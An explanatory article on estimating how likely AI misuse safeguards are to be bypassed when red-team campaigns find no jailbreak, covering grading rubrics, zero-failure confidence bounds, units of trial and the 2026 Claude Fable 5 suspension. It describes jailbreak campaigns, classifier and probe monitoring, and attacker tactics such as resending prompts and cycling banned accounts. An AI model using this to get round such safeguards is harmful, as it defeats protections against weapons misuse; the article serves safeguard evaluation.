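# How low is the chance of bypassing an AI safeguard when red teaming finds no bypass?

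## What is being estimated when a red team finds no bypass?

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, try to stop people from using the models to do serious harm. They worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer systems. A misuse safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping with such harm. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers usually combine several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block harmful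 ones), customer identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reported vulnerabilities, and frequent retraining to fix newly discovered ones.

A bypass, or jailbreak, is an input or series of inputs that gets harmful help past the safeguard. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. A partial jailbreak works on only some of them, or draws out less detail than an unprotected model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks. Someone without training cannot check the answers, so the method has to be reliable. A weapons project has many steps, so the method has to work on nearly all the questions that come up. The answers also have to be specific, because general knowledge is not enough.

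Studies define "universal" differently. Clymer and colleagues require an attack to get the same response that unrestricted access would give. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The definition also matters outside research. In June 2026 Anthropic played down a potential bypass of its Fable model as narrow and non-universal, and said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. In July FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, so someone who hears only "no jailbreak found" cannot tell whether the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks or narrow ones.

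A red team is a group of people who search a system for such weaknesses. Its key advantage over a fixed set of test questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that it can adapt its attacks to the system. A red-team campaign is an organised search with a stated target, period and reward. OpenAI runs one as a standing programme. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and can earn up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of the model's biological safeguards, with smaller sums possible for partial findings. Other campaigns are largely automated. In FAR.AI's campaign, software randomly assembled 1,000 of the 1,500 attacks on each model from publicly documented techniques, and experts guided the other 500.

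### How a response comes to count as harmful

A red team must decide what counts as a bypass before it can report finding none. The method of Sharma and colleagues has become common. Testers put each target question to a "helpful-only" model, a version that has not been trained to refuse. A language model uses the helpful-only model's answers to write a rubric, a list of the facts that a useful answer would contain. A second language model scores each red teamer's response against the rubric, and the testers compare that score with the average score of the helpful-only answers. When deciding whether to pay a reward, Sharma and colleagues counted a question as answered if a response scored at least half that average.

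*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and an automated grader judges the response harmful. The grader compares the response with an unprotected Gemini model's answer to the original question, before any rewording by the attacker. Without that comparison, an attacker could reword a question until it was harmless, get an answer, and appear to have succeeded.

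Graders sometimes flag harmless responses as successful attacks and sometimes miss real successes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated attack tools, describes a test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching graders flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless responses. If one attempt in a hundred were a real success, only about 3% of the responses flagged by such a grader would be real successes. A person can correct the false alarms by reading the flagged responses. The missed 10% is a worse problem when a red team finds no bypass, because a missed success is recorded as a failed attack and nobody goes back to read it.

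Rubric grading is more careful than pattern-matching, though Sharma and colleagues concede that theirs may have erred in both directions. They mostly observed overcounting. The highest-scoring reports had exploited the way the rubric awards points and were, in their judgement, much less useful than the scores implied. Overcounting is the safer error for a claim of zero bypasses.

### Anthropic's production-system campaign

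Anthropic has published both the protocol and the counts of one large campaign, which makes it a good case to reason about. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the safeguard as production-grade. A probe, a cheap detector that works on the model's internal activity while it writes, monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The final decision rests on a weighted combination of the two scores. The system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a month's trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure belongs in any reading of the red-team result, since a safeguard that refused everything would survive any campaign. (The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested a year earlier refused about 44% of traffic.)

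The red teamers had direct access to the protected model and eight target questions, all related to CBRN. Their task was to develop a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight. Rewards went up to $35,000 and rose with the number of questions answered, and each response that reached 75% of an unprotected model's detail earned a bonus. The organisers also supplied practice questions with their rubrics, and asked participants to record how they developed each attack and how long it took.

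Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effort took 1,736 hours and included about 198,000 attempts. They calculated the hours from usage logs by counting five-minute windows in which a participant was active. They counted as attempts only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for the free access. These figures imply about 114 attempts an hour, so many of the attempts were probably small variations on one another or made by scripts.

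No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. One attack got more than five answers at that level, which the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability, and it took its finder 30 hours. In its public summary, Anthropic reports the same outcome but leaves room for a later discovery: no red teamer "has yet discovered a universal jailbreak".

Whether this campaign found one universal jailbreak or none depends on the definition, even before any statistical analysis. The high-risk vulnerability must have yielded answers to six or seven of the eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries", which six of eight would satisfy. Under FAR.AI's threshold, seven of eight would qualify, but six, exactly three quarters, would fall just short.

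### Existence, chance per attempt, chance per year

Suppose a red team finds no bypass under the strict definition. A reader may still take "no bypass found" as an answer to any of three questions: whether a bypass exists, how likely a single attempt is to succeed, or how likely it is that some attacker will succeed over a year of use. Readers can easily confuse these questions, and the same campaign can provide strong evidence about one and almost no evidence about another.

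Whether any bypass exists is the hardest thing to estimate. For a given model and safeguard, either some method gets through or none does, so the probability that a bypass exists can only be a degree of belief. A failed search should lower that belief only to the extent that the search would have found a bypass if one existed. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when harmful responses are rare, a clean test is almost as probable for a model that can produce them as for one that cannot, so it barely changes the odds. However, a single reproduced bypass is almost conclusive evidence that one exists.

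Kaur's argument applies better to a fixed list of prompts than to a skilled campaign. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, then by her own arithmetic its failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Those percentages are illustrative, and few developers publish measured ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lack of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited.

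Developers do not claim that no bypass exists. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defences are perfectly robust, and Anthropic says the same of every AI system on the market. Amy Chang, who leads research on AI threats at Cisco, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. If they are right, a red-teaming campaign should estimate how hard a bypass is to find rather than whether one exists.

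The chance per attempt, or bypass probability, is the share of attempts of a stated kind, by a stated type of attacker, that get through. Kaur argues that this share depends not only on the model but also on how the testers attack, how they score, which threat they have in mind and how they sample, so it can change while the model stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, or one in 198,000. That figure is specific to paid red teamers, eight questions and one grading scheme.

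Statisticians can draw conclusions about such a rate from a count of zero in two ways. The classical method gives an upper bound at a confidence level, which is the share of repeated campaigns in which a bound calculated the same way would be correct. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, the probability distribution someone holds for the unknown rate before the test, and ends with a posterior, the distribution they should hold after seeing the result.

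In one of Kaur's examples, a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful response. This gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate at 95% confidence, provided the prompts behave as independent trials. For someone who initially thought true rates of 0.1% and 0.05% were equally likely, the same result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, lowering its probability from 50% to about 43%. The bound may sound impressive, but this person has learned very little about which rate is correct because both are well below it.

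FAR.AI reports its results in dollars instead. Its search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 after spending about $58, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro after about $278. The same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI reports the cost for those models as above $14,200. Like the 0.57%, that figure is a bound. It reflects how much FAR.AI spent before it stopped, and the true cost to an attacker using the same search could be slightly or enormously higher.

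The chance of a bypass per year is what matters to anyone outside the company, and it depends on facts that no red team can supply, such as how many attempts attackers will make. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of bypassing the same safeguard, a thousand attempts in a year would give a 0.1% chance of at least one bypass, a million would give 63%, and ten million would make one almost certain. Independence is a simplifying assumption here, because real attackers learn from failure and share what works.

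The number of attackers is poorly known. After OpenAI made ChatGPT more capable in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people started asking it about poisons and bioweapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Digital Trends. Asking such questions is much less than a determined attack, but it suggests that the number of attackers is not negligible.

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate yearly risk from a red-teaming campaign. Each red teamer's work yields a curve that relates hours spent to harmful requests fulfilled, and the developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as account bans. The developer then estimates how long people with bad intentions would be willing to persist, and how likely they would be to cause harm with no AI, with an unprotected model, and with a protected model that requires those extra hours. A campaign that finds no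 bypass counts as a delay imposed on attackers, so the developer doesn't need to claim that the safeguard is unbreakable. The method assumes, among other things, that the average red teamer is more competent than the average novice attacker and has strong reasons to try.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious about this step. It recommends giving red teams extra advantages, since a bad actor might put in much more effort than a red team does. It also says that current methods can measure how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

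The red team in the Anthropic campaign spent 1,736 hours, about one person's working year. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. If fifty such novices in a year each spent two 40-hour weeks just on trying to bypass the safeguard, that would total 4,000 hours, more than twice the red team's time, though they would presumably achieve less per hour.

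## How does a run of zero failures give an upper bound?

The classical bound is an upper limit on the chance that a single attempt bypasses the safeguard. A safeguard that is easy to bypass is unlikely to withstand a long series of attempts, so when one does, a high bypass probability becomes hard to believe. The bound is the value above which we can rule out bypass probabilities at a chosen standard of proof. "Success" here always means the attacker's success, which is a bypass and therefore a failure of the safeguard.

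### From a clean run to 3/n

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts, each with the same probability p of producing a bypass. Each attempt has probability 1 − p of producing no bypass, so the probability that all n produce none is (1 − p)^n. For 100 attempts, this is about 1 in 38,000 if p = 10% and 37% if p = 1%. Finding no bypass in 100 attempts therefore almost rules out a bypass probability of 10%, but is only weak evidence against 1%.

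The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.9705, so the bound is 2.95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small early trials of medical treatments, derives the same formula with a general error rate α in place of 0.05. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, and the bound for 100 attempts with no bypass rises to 4.5%.

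*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a medical case with the same numbers. A hospital starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without cardiac monitors, and after six months and 100 patients nobody has had a cardiac arrest. By the formula, the true rate could still be nearly three in a hundred.

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is close to 3 and p is close to 3/n. For n = 100, this shortcut gives 3% instead of 2.95%. It always overestimates the bound, but the error matters only for small n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that with 20 trials the shortcut gives 15% and the exact formula 14%. With three trials the shortcut gives 100%, which is uninformative.

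If p equaled the upper bound, a second campaign of the same size would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bypass. So at this confidence level, finding no bypass in one campaign does not rule out a safeguard that an identical campaign would very probably break.

The shortcut is known as the rule of three. It is usually cited to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" According to the passage that Eypasch and colleagues quote from it, someone who has seen no event in n patients can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature earlier, to 1975, and calls its origin unknown. Kaur applies the 1983 result to AI red teaming and does not claim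 that the mathematics is new.

### Why some tables give 3.6% instead of 2.95%

The 2.95% figure is a one-sided bound, so the whole 5% allowance for error is for the possibility that p is higher than the bound. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which also has a lower limit and allows 2.5% for error at each end.

The standard exact 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of seeing the observed number of bypasses or fewer is 2.5%. With no bypasses in n trials, this means (1 − p)^n = 0.025, so the limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is close to 3.69/n because ln 0.025 is −3.69. For 100 trials without a bypass, the limit is 3.62%, which agrees with the 0.036 in James Hanley's table *95% Confidence Intervals for a proportion based on an observed proportion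 y/n*.

The lower limit is zero, and no probability can be lower, so the 2.5% allowance at the lower end goes unused. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, points out that the supposed 95% interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. The higher figure is fine as long as the reader knows that it applies. The one-sided version of Clopper-Pearson, which uses 5% instead of 2.5%, is exactly the formula derived above, and the rule of three approximates it.

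| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Exact upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.62% |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.71% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

People do confuse one-sided and two-sided limits. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* labels 3/n as the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval and calls it conservative, but 3/n is about a fifth lower than the two-sided limit. An error of that size rarely changes a decision, but it can make one developer's safeguard look better than another's when the only difference is the formula.

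### Counting hours instead of attempts

The same reasoning works when testers measure effort in hours. If bypasses occur at a constant rate of r per hour, we can divide a campaign of T hours into n short slices, each with a probability of about rT/n of containing a bypass. The chance that no slice contains one is about (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as the slices get shorter. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on r of 2.996/T, or roughly 3/T per hour.

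Hanley's course notes, *the 'proportion' parameter (π)* (2022), give a medical example of this version. In a trial of a vaccine against the virus HPV-16, none of the vaccinated women became infected in 11,084 woman-years of observation. The rule gives an upper bound of 2.7 infections per 10,000 woman-years. In the placebo group, 41 women became infected over almost the same observation time, or 37 per 10,000 woman-years. The placebo group shows that the researchers would have seen infections if the vaccine had done nothing. A red team that attacks only the protected model has no such comparison to show whether its attacks would have succeeded without the safeguard.

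In 1,736 hours of work on the Anthropic campaign, nobody found an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. If such attacks turned up at a constant rate r, the upper bound on r would be 3/1,736 per hour, or about one per 580 hours. The chance of success in t hours is 1 − e^(−rt), so at that rate someone would have just under a 7% chance of succeeding in a 40-hour week. The campaign also logged about 198,000 attempts, which gives a bound of one in 66,000 per attempt. This is the same bound in different units, since the campaign averaged 114 attempts an hour, but it sounds far more reassuring. The choice of unit starts to matter when the formula's assumptions fail.

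### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. Over many campaigns, at least 95% of the upper limits will be at or above the true p, counting the higher limits from campaigns that do find bypasses. The limit from any one campaign is either right or wrong, so a bound of 2.95% does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below 2.95%.

If a safeguard has a true bypass probability of 4%, a campaign of 100 attempts has a 1.7% chance of finding no bypass. The red team would then report an upper bound of 2.95%, which is false. In the other 98.3% of campaigns, the red team finds at least one bypass and the method gives an upper bound of 4.7% or more, which is correct. The method is therefore correct more often than its 95% confidence level requires, but every campaign that finds no bypass in this safeguard produces a false bound.

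Against a safeguard with a true bypass probability of 2%, a campaign of 100 attempts finds no bypass 13% of the time, and the 2.95% bound is correct every time. After a clean result, the probability that p is below 2.95% depends partly on how common such safeguards were to begin with. The 100 attempts contain no information about that, so anyone who wants this probability has to supply a prior. Hanley's notes make the same distinction between frequentist methods, such as this bound, which give probabilities for the data, and Bayesian methods, which give probabilities for the unknown proportion.

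A 95% bound is still useful without a prior. The method for calculating it rarely understates p, whatever p is, and two people with very different opinions of the safeguard will calculate the same number from the same test results.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. According to the same notes, this holds when the number of trials is fixed, the trials are independent, and the probability of success is the same in each. The formula also assumes that every success is noticed, which is easy to forget because this assumption is not in the algebra.

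Red-teaming attempts plainly don't all have the same chance of success. An expert's fiftieth attempt is likelier to work than a novice's first. If the attempts are independent, the formula still bounds their average chance, because unequal chances make a clean run less probable than it would be if every attempt had the average chance. But it doesn't bound the chance of the best attempts. Suppose that 90 of 100 attempts have no chance of working and the other ten have a 20% chance each. The average is 2%, and the campaign will find no bypass about 11% of the time. An attacker who makes only the better kind of attempt then has a 20% chance with each one, nearly seven times the reported bound. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no limit on the rate of harm under another, unless there is some reason to link the two. It is harder to say whether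 a safeguard has a stable probability of being bypassed at all when attackers learn.

Attempts that resemble one another are not independent. Hanley's notes include an exercise on whether the binomial distribution applies to a survey of how many girls are protected against rubella, which samples 20 girls from each of five schools. If girls at the same school tend to share the same vaccination history, the survey gives less information than a survey of 100 girls chosen at random. The same is true of rewordings of a single prompt. If a red team tries ten ideas in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, it has really run ten trials. The bound is then 26%, instead of the 2.95% that 100 independent trials would give. Weaker resemblance has a smaller effect in the same direction. Kaur notes that any positive correlation within groups of prompts makes a clean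 result more probable, so a bound based on the raw number of prompts will be too low.

The bound also depends on whether the grader notices successful bypasses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that report no adverse events to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. If a grader misses bypasses at random and recognises a share s of them, the test gives a bound on s × p, so the bound on p is the original figure divided by s. For 100 attempts with no recorded bypass, the bound rises from 2.95% to 3.3% if the grader catches 90% of bypasses, and to 5.9% if it catches half. A grader that never recognises some kind of bypass is a much bigger problem, because the campaign then gives no bound for that kind.

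The stopping rule has to be stated, but it matters less than textbooks might suggest. A team that plans to stop at the first bypass or after 100 attempts, whichever comes first, gets the same bound from a clean run as a team that always makes 100, because a clean run has the same probability under both plans. The bound becomes unreliable when organisers choose which attempts to report based on the results. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of a bypass, and the organisers run the 100-attempt campaign twenty times, then publish only a clean run. Each run has slightly less than a 5% chance of being clean, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the twenty is. Someone who reads only about that run will calculate an upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true rate of 3%.

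### The trouble with reporting 0%

Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that bypassed the safeguard. When no attempt succeeds, this rate is 0%, which is a poor estimate of the chance of bypassing the safeguard.

The most familiar way to calculate a margin of error, the Wald interval taught in introductory courses, doesn't work when the observed rate is zero. It estimates the margin from that rate, so the margin is also zero. Hanley gives the example of no successes in five trials, where the method produces an interval from 0% to 0%, which he calls nonsensical. The exact upper limit in his table is 52%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, notes that the common approximations cannot be used when a study records no adverse events, and that such studies commonly report no interval.

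Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Although every series therefore had a rate of 0% for such injuries, the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some series included many more patients than others. Eypasch and colleagues call it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

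An attack success rate of 0% can even be weaker evidence of a low bypass probability than a rate above zero. Suppose one safeguard withstood all 50 attempts to bypass it, and another failed in 2 of 1,000. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the bypass probability is 5.8% for the first and about 0.6% for the second, even though a ranking by attack success rate would put the first safeguard ahead.

Treating the observed zero as the exact rate can badly distort further calculations. *The First Positive* considers a test for a disease that affects one person in 250,000, with no false positives in 13,000 samples. If the false-positive rate is exactly zero, anyone who tests positive certainly has the disease. If the rate is one in 13,000, the probability that they have it is 4.9%, and at the rule-of-three bound of three in 13,000, it is below 2%. A developer makes the same mistake by multiplying a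 0% attack success rate by the expected number of attacks, which gives zero expected bypasses however many attackers there are.

Reading the upper bound as an estimate can overstate the chance of a bypass. A short campaign that finds no bypass gives a high bound even if the safeguard is excellent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug regulation. Regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in the trials, which can overstate how common they are.

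A report can easily avoid both mistakes by giving the number of trials along with the number of successes. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one measured harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures described how the trials depended on one another.

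## What counts as one trial, and what counts as a bypass?

The number of trials depends on what counts as one. In Anthropic's red teaming of the safeguard on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a trial could be one of about 198,000 attempts, one of 1,736 hours, or the whole campaign. No attack worked on all eight questions, so any of these counts can be n in the zero-failure formula. The resulting upper bound on the chance of a bypass ranges from 0.0015% if each attempt is a trial to 95% if the whole campaign is one trial.

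| Unit | Trials without a bypass | 95% upper bound | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | about 198,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | How likely is one more query like these to succeed? |
| Hour | 1,736 | 0.17% | How likely is one more hour of such work to succeed? |
| Campaign | 1 | 95% | How likely is a new team with the same resources to succeed? |

An attacker's chance of success grows with each hour of trying. At the hourly bound of 0.17%, it reaches 50% after about 400 hours, which is ten working weeks for one person or two for a team of five. At the per-query bound, it reaches 50% after about 46,000 queries.

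The bounds are consistent with one another. Under each one, the chance that an identical second campaign would find a bypass could be as high as 95%. The per-query and hourly figures are smaller only because they divide that chance among smaller units of work, which is valid only if the units are independent.

The choice of unit matters most when someone asks about an attack smaller than the campaign. Under the per-query bound, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries has at most a 1.5% chance of success. With the campaign as the unit, the upper bound is 95%, because a single trial doesn't show how the chance grows with effort.

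### Who needs which unit

A rate per query suits the monitoring done by a company that runs a model, because the company sees queries arriving. Cunningham and colleagues prefer that rate because they tested four systems in campaigns of different sizes, and a bigger campaign will usually find more weaknesses. They compared the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions, per thousand queries. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous generation of the safeguard, or 0.019 per thousand. Against the production system they found one in 198,000, or 0.005 per thousand.

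Dividing by queries adjusts for the size of a campaign but doesn't remove the effect of chance. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Four of the 13 attacks on the older system answered all eight questions. At that rate, a campaign of 198,000 queries would find no such attack about a third of the time, even if every query were independent. The organisers also replaced four of the eight target questions and raised the top reward between the two campaigns, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

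Hours are more useful for judging whether attackers would give up, which is how Clymer and colleagues use them in their safety case. Anthropic's count of hours comes from usage logs and leaves out time spent thinking away from the keyboard, so the real effort was probably larger and the hourly bound is probably somewhat too high.

The campaign is the natural unit for a government or company board that worries about one capable, organised group, because such a group won't stop after a single query or hour. The board or government needs to know whether the group would bypass the safeguard by the end of its campaign. One campaign that finds no bypass gives little evidence about this. At 95% confidence, it rules out only a success rate above 95% for such campaigns.

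One attacker can also count as one trial, which helps estimate how many people out of a thousand would succeed. If 50 people had worked separately and none had found a bypass, the upper bound on each person's chance of success would be 5.8%.

### An expert who adapts has run one trial

Kaur argues that a whole adaptive red-teaming campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of earlier answers, the probes are not independent and don't all have the same chance of success. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator, or a different random seed if the attacker is software, and carrying nothing over from the first. Counting the hundred probes separately inflates the number of trials, n, a hundredfold. Kaur considers this the most likely way for someone to misapply her framework in the evaluator's favour.

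The result for another of Anthropic's systems supports her. Red teamers in the company's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to a two-stage version of the safeguard and found no attack that answered all the target questions in detail. If each query counts as one trial, the upper bound on the chance of a bypass is about one in 190,000. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound may well have been correct for queries like those in the programme, but it didn't show what a different team could do.

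The count is less clear for a programme with many participants. By Kaur's criteria, two people who work separately and share nothing have run two trials, but each is a trial of one person's effort, not of the whole programme's. If they exchange notes, the count falls toward one.

Counting campaigns also leaves out differences in effort and skill. An afternoon's work by a novice counts as one trial, and so do 1,736 hours of work by paid red teamers. If they find nothing, both give a bound of 95%, because the bound depends only on the number of trials, but the second result deserves more trust. Kaur's comparison of success rates against unsafe and acceptable models does capture the difference. In her illustration, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean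 prompts from a fixed list would provide for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

### Prompts or responses?

Fixed lists of prompts raise the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 description of the model and its test results. Testers used 328 prompts, and four of them produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Each of the four prompts produced between one and five, so the share of harmful responses is somewhere between 0.24% and 1.2%.

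Kaur argues that deployment claims should use the rate per response, because users receive responses. That seems right for ordinary users, but an attacker can resend a prompt until it works. For attackers, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in five tries is arguably more informative.

If the testers had found no harmful responses, the bound would have been 0.91% with each of the 328 prompts counted as a trial, or 0.18% with each of the 1,640 responses counted as one. A developer could make the second bound as low as it liked by sampling more responses to the same prompts.

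### When a figure per query is still useful

Despite Kaur's argument, the per-query figure is still useful when an attacker's queries are limited. Some attackers pay for every query, and some lose their accounts after the safeguard flags enough of their queries. Suppose a company bans an account after 100 suspicious queries. At the per-query bound from Anthropic's campaign, an attacker would have a 0.15% chance of success with each account and would need about 460 accounts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

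This calculation assumes that a real attacker's queries resemble the red team's, which is doubtful. The organisers gave participants free access. Someone who had to pay or risk a ban would probably choose each query more carefully, and could have a higher chance of a bypass per query. The number of queries is uncertain too, because Anthropic's count may include practice and harmless requests. If only half were real attempts, the bound would double to 3 in 100,000.

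Monitoring makes each query riskier for an attacker. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic requires that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it can study and counter jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A limit on queries gives much less protection against someone who copies a working method from another attacker, because they may succeed on the first try.

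### When two success rates measure the same thing

The definition of a bypass can matter as much as the unit. Kaur points out that the scoring rule determines what counts as an event, and therefore the event's rate. A stricter grader that flags borderline responses will give the same model a higher harm rate. If the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's campaign counts as a bypass, the upper bound rises to 2.4 in 100,000 per query and 0.27% per hour. If the whole campaign is one trial, the upper bound is 100%, because the only trial succeeded.

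In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study that reported success on 89% of harmful requests for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The study judged the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each request for the new method, but only a single response for the older one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time, so the two percentages don't show which method is better. The same researchers also sent plain requests, with no attack added, to a model from 2023. With 50 tries per request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least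 once. The best specialised attack in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different grader.

The number of tries matters just as much when the count is zero. The bound of 0.57% comes from 520 clean prompts, with one response to each. If every further try had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 392 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A report of "no harmful responses" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of tries per question.

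A test can also fail to measure harm at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, and between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded without any attack. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy and that seven were borderline. Graders can also distort comparisons between systems. In a worked example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet their expected scores are 46% and 60%.

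In June 2026, a commercial model was suspended amid a dispute over whether an answer was harmful and how much a bypass had to unlock to matter.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

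In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. It also said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks and that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. If the testing took 3,000 hours, for example, the upper bound on the chance of finding a universal jailbreak would be 0.1% per hour. The result gives no bound for narrow jailbreaks, because Anthropic didn't report how many the testers found.

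Two days after the launch, Amazon gave the Trump administration a report showing that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw it, citing a national security threat without giving further details.

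That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Officials saw the bypass as serious. One told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a much stronger claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

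The government also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and that none of this would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never refused to fix anything.

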